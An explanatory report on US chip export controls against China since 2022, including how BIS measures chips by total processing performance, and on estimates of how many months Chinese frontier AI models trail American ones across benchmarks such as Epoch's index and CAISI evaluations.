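# US semiconductor export controls and how far China trails in frontier AI

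## Chips, computing power and the US rules since 2022

US export controls restrict the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), the machines that make those chips, and the memory that goes into them. The present system dates from October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, has revised it repeatedly. The latest major change took effect on November 19, 2026. One purpose of the controls is to keep the United States ahead of China in AI.

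Before 2022, US controls mostly targeted particular Chinese companies. In 2019 the first Trump administration cut off the telecommunications maker Huawei from US technology, including chips. The 2022 rules cover the whole country, and people have argued about their effect from the start. In *Ball game's over* (2026), Brookings says Chinese AI models are months behind American ones and attributes the gap to a shortage of computing power caused by the controls. It also argues that China learned to do without American chips because of the controls, and that US firms lost the Chinese market. Both effects can be real, and the dispute is largely about which is bigger.

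The worry about Chinese competitors dates back to comments on the first rule, when a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it shared the concern about controls that put US companies at a disadvantage, and that it intended to keep these controls as focused as possible.

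### What an AI chip does

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by these weights and adds up the results, which takes billions of steps called multiply-accumulates. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. An ordinary processor does a few of these steps at a time, while an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or something similar, has thousands of small units that work at once. A chip's advertised speed is generally a peak figure, as the chip designer Qualcomm (2024) points out, and real work runs slower.

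Using more bits for each number makes the calculation more precise and usually the model more accurate, but it also gives the chip more work. Sixteen bits is a common choice for training, and many finished models run on 8 or even 4. According to Qualcomm (2025), going from 16 bits to 8 can double a model's speed. BIS built this trade-off between bits and speed into its definition of a restricted chip.

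Training builds a model by processing trillions of words of text and repeatedly adjusting the model's weights so that it predicts the text a little better. Inference is using the finished model to produce answers. Both use computing power, or "compute", as does running experiments.

A frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, takes an enormous amount of compute to train. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations, a round figure for a very large run in the mid-2020s. The H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 from the American company Nvidia, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a lab might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would take almost 8,000 years to finish the run, and 30,000 would take a little over three months. The lab also needs more chips for experiments before the run and for serving customers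 afterward.

A single chip could not train a large model even with unlimited time, because the model does not fit in its memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 25 chips, and training needs several times that space for intermediate results. Developers therefore have to split the model across many chips that constantly pass results to one another, which makes the links between the chips almost as important as the chips themselves.

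Inference is often limited by how fast a chip can read its memory. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the chip must read through the weights that the model uses. A chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second can go through 80 gigabytes of weights fifty times a second, so a single user gets at most about fifty tokens a second, however fast the chip multiplies. When a chip serves many users at once, each reading can produce tokens for all of them, but memory speed remains a common bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* calls faster memory arguably the most important improvement in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell chips read up to 8 terabytes (8,000 gigabytes) a second, against 4.8 terabytes for the H200 and 3.4 for the H100.

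### Who makes the parts

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the ones that most AI labs want but owns no factories, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. According to Zhang's *H100 white paper*, the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100, has 54.2 billion transistors and is made on a TSMC process that Nvidia labels 7N, while the H100 has 80 billion and is made on the newer 4N.

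High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the processor and feeds it data very quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same processor, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The H200 runs models faster only because it has six stacks of a more advanced HBM, while the H100 has five stacks of a less advanced kind.

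TSMC in turn depends on the companies that make chipmaking equipment. Lithography tools, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto silicon, are the hardest to replace. Factories use extreme ultraviolet light for the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that do this. Other steps rely heavily on American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

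The chip supply chain has several points where one firm or a few firms could stop the flow, and most of them are outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law abroad. It covers a foreign-made chip if the chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory where an essential machine is itself such a product. Test equipment counts as essential. Since advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, a company can need a US license to export a chip from Taiwan to China. The United States also pressed its allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023.

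### What officials said the controls were for

On September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. He called that longstanding policy a "sliding scale" and said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*).

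Sullivan's examples were advanced logic and memory chips, though people often quote the line as if it were about AI models. He mentioned AI elsewhere in the speech, as one of several computing technologies that deserved priority. A lead in chips may well produce a lead in AI, but that is a separate claim, which most of the evidence is needed to test.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified the first rule by citing China's military modernization (nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and faster military decisions) and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Alan Estevez, who then ran the agency, spoke of keeping sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), and nobody quoted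 there mentioned slowing down Chinese chatbots.

BIS justified restricting every buyer in China, rather than only the military, by citing "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defense industry. This policy makes the final use of a chip hard to know, so controls that depend on an exporter's knowledge of that use lose their force. In 2023 BIS also argued that frontier AI models could themselves improve the design of weapons, and that the chips for training such models were therefore a security matter whoever owned them. On paper, this argument made denying chips to the military nearly the same policy as slowing China's AI.

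Sullivan's and Estevez's aims still have to be judged on different evidence. An army that wants to run an existing model for logistics or target recognition can probably manage with a modest number of chips, which it might smuggle in or buy at home. A lab that wants to train a frontier model needs tens of thousands. Controls that let some chips through could therefore hold back Chinese labs, as Sullivan wants, without keeping AI out of the Chinese military, as Estevez wants. The length of the US lead in AI is useful evidence about the first aim but rather weak evidence about the second.

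The stated aim has since changed again. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS made it possible to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, citing American technological superiority and leadership in AI. By then Nvidia was selling its more powerful Blackwell chips in the US. Selling China the previous generation looks much like the sliding scale that Sullivan had said was over.

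### What the rules restrict

BIS put AI chips above a certain performance level on its control list, along with computers that contain them, and separately restricted items bound for Chinese supercomputers. Exporters can still export these items if they get a license, and their chances largely depend on the review policy. BIS will nearly always refuse a license under a "presumption of denial", whereas an applicant has a real chance under "case-by-case" review. In 2022 BIS set a presumption of denial for most applications to sell these AI chips to China.

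The controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to stop China from making equivalents at home. They cover specified tools wherever in China they are going, and also a much wider range of goods if the destination is a factory for advanced chips. BIS drew the line for such factories in 2022 at three levels:

- logic chips, the kind that compute, at 16 or 14 nanometers or below with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors;
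- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

License applications for Chinese-owned factories above that line face a presumption of denial, while those for foreign-owned factories in China are reviewed case by case. The rule also requires American citizens and companies to get a license to support advanced chip production at Chinese factories, even when the goods involved are not American. Parts that would help Chinese firms build their own chipmaking tools require licenses too.

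The newest controls cover memory and other components. BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. HBM was already a warning sign under the 2023 rule, under which a chip factory should be suspicious of an order from a Chinese-headquartered company if the chip will have HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, slightly fewer than the A100's 54.2 billion.

Since November 2023, the US has required a license to export advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever those companies operate. After some confusion over whether this rule still held, BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries.

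### How BIS measures a chip

Under the 2022 rule on advanced chips, a chip needed a license only if it reached both 4,800 for processing performance and 600 gigabytes a second for transferring data to other chips. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, notes that the A100 and H100 met both thresholds and that Nvidia made altered versions for China, the A800 and H800. These versions had slower links to other chips. In 2023 BIS dropped the data-transfer threshold and kept the processing threshold of 4,800.

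What that figure measures is total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 is there because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. In practice, then, TPP is the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits. BIS gives its own example: a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16.

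Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its calculations. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so the result is about the same at either precision. If the results differ, BIS uses the highest. TPP counts only "dense" calculation, in which the chip skips nothing. Many chips can skip zeros in suitably prepared data, which NVIDIA says doubles standard performance, and speeds measured this way are a common source of inflated figures.

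The A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4% above the 4,800 threshold. The H100 performs 989 trillion, for a TPP of 15,824, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker relative of the H100, to comply with the controls. CompareAll's *NVIDIA GeForce H20 (96GB)* lists it at 148 trillion, which gives a TPP of 2,368, about half the threshold. CompareAll is a weak source, but its figure is consistent with Architects' Tech Alliance's *Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference Chips*, which independently puts the H20 at roughly half the performance of an A100 and a seventh of an H100.

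The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures a stock of AI chips by the number of H100s with the same peak operations per second. At 16-bit precision, an A100 counts as 0.32 H100e and an H20 as about 0.15. The training run that took 30,000 H100s would need about 200,000 H20s to finish in the same time, assuming equal efficiency.

TPP alone would have left a way out, since a buyer could order more chips, each of them smaller and below the limit. In 2023 BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimeters. (Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts toward the area.) A small chip on a modern process has a low TPP but a high density. The rule now has two tiers:

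- The upper tier takes in any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier takes in chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The performance density threshold of 5.92 is about what a processor would have if it just reached a total processing performance of 4,800 on a die of about 810 square millimeters, which is close to the size of the A100 and the H100.

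| Chip | Dense speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | TPP relative to 4,800 | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 1.04 times | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 times | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.49 times | 2.9 |

The densities are based on processor areas of 826 square millimeters for the A100 and 814 for the other two. With a TPP just under 2,400 and a density under 3.2, the H20 also fell outside the lower tier. The Institute for Progress describes the H100 and H200 as almost ten times over the limit, which is correct if the limit is the lower tier's TPP threshold of 1,600.

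Under the 2023 rules, exporters of lower-tier data center chips only had to notify BIS and wait 25 days to see whether it objected. Chips that were not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming cards, were not on the list if their TPP was below 4,800.

TPP doesn't measure memory, which is important for running large models. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM, compared with the H100's 80, and Architects' Tech Alliance calculates that it can outdo stronger chips at running these models despite its low rated speed. A limit on operations per second alone therefore restricts training much more than inference. BIS has since started to count memory too. To qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which has the H100's processor and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes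 a second, meets both limits, while a Blackwell chip with 8,000 exceeds the bandwidth limit.

### The main rules by date

Dates for formal rules come from BIS and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Commentaries sometimes contain wrong dates. Brookings, for example, places the first rule in September 2022.

- October 7, 2022: BIS releases the first rule, on chips and chipmaking equipment together. The main equipment controls apply the same day, the limits on Americans' support for Chinese factories on October 12, and the chip controls on October 21.
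- October 25, 2023: the second rule appears, in force from November 17. It brings in performance density, and it extends the license requirement to several dozen more countries to stop chips from reaching China through them.
- December 5, 2024: BIS publishes *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which adds HBM and tightens the equipment controls.
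- January 15, 2025: in its last days the Biden administration publishes the AI diffusion rule. BIS meant it to govern the worldwide spread of large chip clusters and, for the first time, of the weights of certain advanced models. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.
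- April 2025 to January 2026: the Trump administration blocks sales of the H20 in April and reverses itself in July. In December it says it will allow the H200, and the rule that does so takes effect on January 15, 2026.
- November 19, 2026: a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network in another country without importing them, takes effect. BIS, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents it as a way to stop buyers from getting round the chip controls through data centers in third countries.

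The diffusion rule remained in the regulations for a year and a half after the government stopped enforcing it. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). BIS is taking comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027, so its details could still change.

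## How far Chinese models trail, and how the lag is measured

Estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese AI models anywhere from under two months to almost a year behind the best American ones. Much of the spread comes from people measuring different things. On the broadest measures of general ability, the leading Chinese models of spring and summer 2026 were about four to eight months behind, and the average lag since 2023 is about seven months.

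### Looking back and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the US frontier reached the level that the best Chinese model has now. If a Chinese lab releases a model in July that performs like an American model from March, the lag is four months. The forward-looking lag is how long after the best US model a Chinese model will match it. Anyone can work out the backward-looking lag from existing scores, while the forward-looking one is a forecast until the Chinese model arrives. People usually mean the backward-looking lag, according to the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

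The backward-looking lag is the time since US labs passed the current Chinese level. When an American company releases a much better model, Chinese labs have further to go, but the release doesn't change this lag. The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then it drops all at once, so two people who measure it a few weeks apart can get quite different answers.

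A Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one. An analyst can measure the lag from the US model that scored just above it, which gives a shorter lag, or from the one just below, which gives a longer lag. Analysts can instead fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the time between the lines. This smooths out jumps in the scores, but it can hide a real change of pace.

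### Why a percentage is not a number of months

Many headlines give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, where only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If the leader is rated 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and a model 40 points ahead should win about 56% of the votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change that expected win rate, but it would cut the gap to 1.6%. Converting 40 points into months requires knowing how fast ratings rise.

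The same caution applies to the figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm. It put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in a state newspaper, put it at around 3%. A shrinking percentage suggests that Chinese models are improving, but it can also mean that the tests have become too easy. Once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores can barely rise, and weaker models close the gap in scores even if they are still as many months behind.

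### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research group Epoch AI tries to get around worn-out tests with a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it fits statistically to many benchmarks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.) Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

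A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150, a model with a capability of 155 should score 73% with a slope of 0.2 and 92% with a slope of 0.5. A computer calculates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

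This means models can be compared even if they took different tests, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test counts. Epoch AI explains that harder benchmarks reveal more about general capability, and that a highly specialized model can get a low ECI even if it is very good in its own field. The scale has no maximum and its zero point is arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

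Epoch AI found that the US frontier has gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under a month of progress. Scores for recent models are uncertain, with a 90% interval that usually extends two or three points, or roughly two months, in each direction.

### Seven months on average

Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and counted the time since the best US model last scored no higher. It treated scores within one point as equal. Epoch left out each country's first model in the data because it was probably not at the true frontier.

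The 14-month maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model matched it until May 2024. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no model since has led for much more than three months. The early figures, which raise the average, therefore largely reflect one unusual model.

Another approach is to count the months from each record-setting US model until a Chinese model scored at least as high. The forum post *How far behind are open models* does something similar for individual benchmarks. The table shows these lags based on Epoch's scores as of September 1, 2026. The Chinese models come from Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM).

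| US model | Released | ECI | First Chinese model to score as high | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
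| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | None by September 1, 2026 | More than 5.9 |

The seven completed waits average 6.7 months. They show no clear trend, especially since each could easily be off by a month or two.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, was the best Chinese model in the September data, with a score of 157.3. By Epoch's rule, it was 4.4 months behind when it came out. The 90% interval for its score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which is consistent with a lag of about three to seven months. No Chinese model had beaten it by September 1, so the passage of time alone had increased the lag to almost six months.

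OpenAI and Anthropic alone make up the "US frontier" in these data. Kimi K3 scored higher than any model from Meta or xAI and about the same as Google's best at the time, Gemini 3.7 Flash (157.1). Meta, xAI and Google can buy American chips freely, so companies that aren't under export controls can also be a few months behind the leaders.

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, while the leading US models are closed. The gap between the countries therefore looks much like the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months and eight ECI points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points would be almost seven months. A gap in points doesn't convert directly into a lag even on this scale, partly because a new US model widens the gap in points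 on the day it comes out but doesn't change the backward-looking lag.

### The US government's tests

The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out some eight months earlier. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated one capability score per model, weighting the five fields equally. Its method is a simpler version of Epoch's that lets tasks differ in difficulty but assumes success rates rise equally steeply with capability on every task.

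The size of the gap depended on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on problems from a Princeton mathematics contest. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, DeepSeek scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. The gap was far larger on the two tests whose questions are not public. DeepSeek scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and 44% to 78% on PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

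DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks put the model level with US models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure therefore rests partly on tests that outsiders cannot examine, and there are several reasons to be wary of it:

- CAISI built PortBench itself and had not published a full description when it reported the results, so nobody else could check whether the tasks were fair.
- It limited how much text a model could process on each task, which hurts models that need more steps to reach an answer.
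- It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates".

These concerns are reasonable, but the result holds up fairly well. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the scores, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one public science test to make sure it was running the model properly. The gap was also large on a public set of hacking challenges, where DeepSeek got an estimated 32% and GPT-5.5 got 71%, so secret tests cannot explain all of it. The best check is the index that Epoch, a separate organization, compiles from a different mix of benchmarks. It gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150.

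DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by eight months, but China as a whole probably trailed by less. Epoch gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, a score of 151.0, about five months behind the US frontier at the time. The intervals for the two models' scores overlap, so their order could be wrong.

CAISI's next results were a little better for China. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% that CAISI had measured for the older Opus 4.6.

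For Kimi K3, the agency has published only a preliminary cybersecurity report with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It gives no lag in months and estimates the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Each task requires a model to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. In the report's tests, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best US models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5.

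Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and it beat GLM-5.2 on both tests. The evaluators had switched off the outer safeguards that ordinary customers face on the US models, so the comparison is with those models' full ability.

### One model, several lags

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail depend heavily on the measure used, as Kimi K3 shows. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that on the day Kimi K3 was released, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Until then, US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The same month, the blogger scaling01 calculated the lag in several ways.

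| Measure | Lag of Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest US models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest US models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Forward-looking, behind Mythos Preview | 11 months (8.7 to 14.4) |

The Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines several benchmarks using weights the firm chooses. By scaling01's count, 58% of the index consists of short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job in many steps. Kimi K3 is strong at both. ECI covers a wider range, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was by then seven months old.

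Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag differ in the same way. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it only 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, while CAISI puts it eight months behind. When scaling01 extended the trends, the projection showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on ECI.

The Artificial Analysis index is probably the better guide to which model is useful for everyday office and coding work. ECI and CAISI's combined score are better for judging whether export controls preserve a general lead in AI, because a country could catch up in web design while remaining well behind in mathematics or hacking.

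The estimate of 11 months comes from projecting the trend in Chinese models' ECI scores. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview for selected organizations on April 7, 2026. Its ECI was about 161 by scaling01's estimate, far above that of any Chinese model at the time, and the trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 on March 7, 2027. The separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it sooner, 8.6 and 8.8 months after the launch.

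This is the weakest figure in the table. It relies on converting Anthropic's private version of the index into Epoch's, and on assuming that Chinese labs keep improving at a constant rate. Epoch later raised Kimi K3's score from a preliminary 155.5 to 157.3, but the same US models were still the nearest to it. By September 1, nearly five months after Mythos Preview launched, no Chinese model had reached 161, so the forward-looking lag was at least that long.

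### What could bias the figures

Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot released Kimi K3's scores on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or handling very long documents. American companies select their benchmarks too, so an estimate of the lag based on any developer's own list deserves little weight.

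Labs can also tune a model to public benchmarks by training it on many similar tasks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 fit this pattern, since both did much better on SWE-Bench Verified than on PortBench, although PortBench may just be harder.

Kimi K3 is a counterexample. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), it came second on a fully private test of office work, in which models produce spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files. It had a rating of 1,543, compared with 1,574 for Fable 5, 1,501 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,347 for Opus 4.8. Tuning to public questions cannot have produced that result, though Moonshot may have trained heavily for this kind of work.

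Every lag so far is between models that the public, or at least some customers, can use. The best model inside an American lab may be months ahead of the best one it sells. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch. The full title of the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the gap at under two months, but a commenter there argued that counting Mythos would make it about six months. Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, but the same commenter guessed that Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

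Internal models matter to the comparison if the concern is AI that speeds up AI research, but they are irrelevant to businesses choosing a supplier.

American labs do more thorough safety testing before releasing their models, which could add another month to the true lag, in scaling01's view. That figure is a guess, and it overlaps with the correction for unreleased models. A finished model waiting for safety tests is unreleased, so adding both corrections would count the same weeks twice.

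Benchmark scores mostly leave out the time and money needed to run a model. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on the private office test and cost more than Opus 4.8. But Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that on its main index K3 cost $0.94 per task, about half as much as Opus 4.8 and slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost only $0.04. CAISI also found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. Chinese models are therefore often cheap for what they can do, though this varies by task.

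The price of one task is also a poor measure of how many tasks a country can run at once. If two countries have equally good models but one has the chips to run ten times as many copies, that country has an advantage that a lag in months doesn't measure.

### The newest models

Epoch's data, from September 1, 2026, predate Google's Gemini 4, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced on October 23. There is less evidence on how these models compare, and it comes from less established tests.

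Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship, on the Artificial Analysis index. By December 4 it scored 46 to 47 on the same index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July, so Artificial Analysis has almost certainly changed the index since then, and the gap cannot be compared with the summer's.

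The same article cites a new measure, the Progress Index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an unnamed closed US model. Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Fable 5, another case of an American company trailing by about half a year.

A harder coding test is less favorable to Chinese models. In *DAYJOB*, the data company Surge AI tests models on 60 tasks that require the judgment of a very senior engineer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, compared with 31.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 45.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, so on this test too, one of the largest American companies was not ahead of Moonshot.

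## How a shortage of chips turns into a lag

A shortage of chips usually delays a lab, which trains smaller models, tests fewer ideas or waits for more chips. It rarely prevents the lab from eventually building a given model. The length of the delay depends on the size of the shortage and on how quickly the leaders' compute and methods are improving.

### What labs do with their chips

A model trained with more computing operations is generally more capable, so the lab with the most chips in one place can train a model that others can't match yet. A lab with fewer chips can run them for longer, but a model that took a year or two to train would be out of date by the time it was released.

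Experiments often take more compute than the final training runs. Researchers try a new method on small models first, and most ideas fail. OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments. It also estimates that by 2025 the company split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference. A lab with a third of the chips can test roughly a third as many ideas, or test the same number on smaller models, where the results are less reliable.

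Reinforcement learning, which labs use to make models reason at length before they answer, depends more on memory. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Much of the work is generating the attempts, which is inference. In ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim complained that Nvidia's H20 kept reaching China despite evidence that such chips enable new reasoning capabilities. The H20's rating of 0.15 H100e therefore understates its value for this kind of training.

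Serving customers brings in money for more chips. A company short of compute has to limit usage, raise prices, cut research or offer a smaller model, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). US labs face these choices too, and Anthropic tightened its usage limits for peak hours in March 2026. But US labs have far more revenue to spend than Chinese ones. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together make from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Low prices and free open-weight models probably also contribute to that difference.

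The newest use of chips is running AI agents that do research. Once a model can write code and run experiments, a lab can turn chips directly into research labor. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Speed rises less than compute because many research steps have to wait for earlier ones.

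### How much compute each country has

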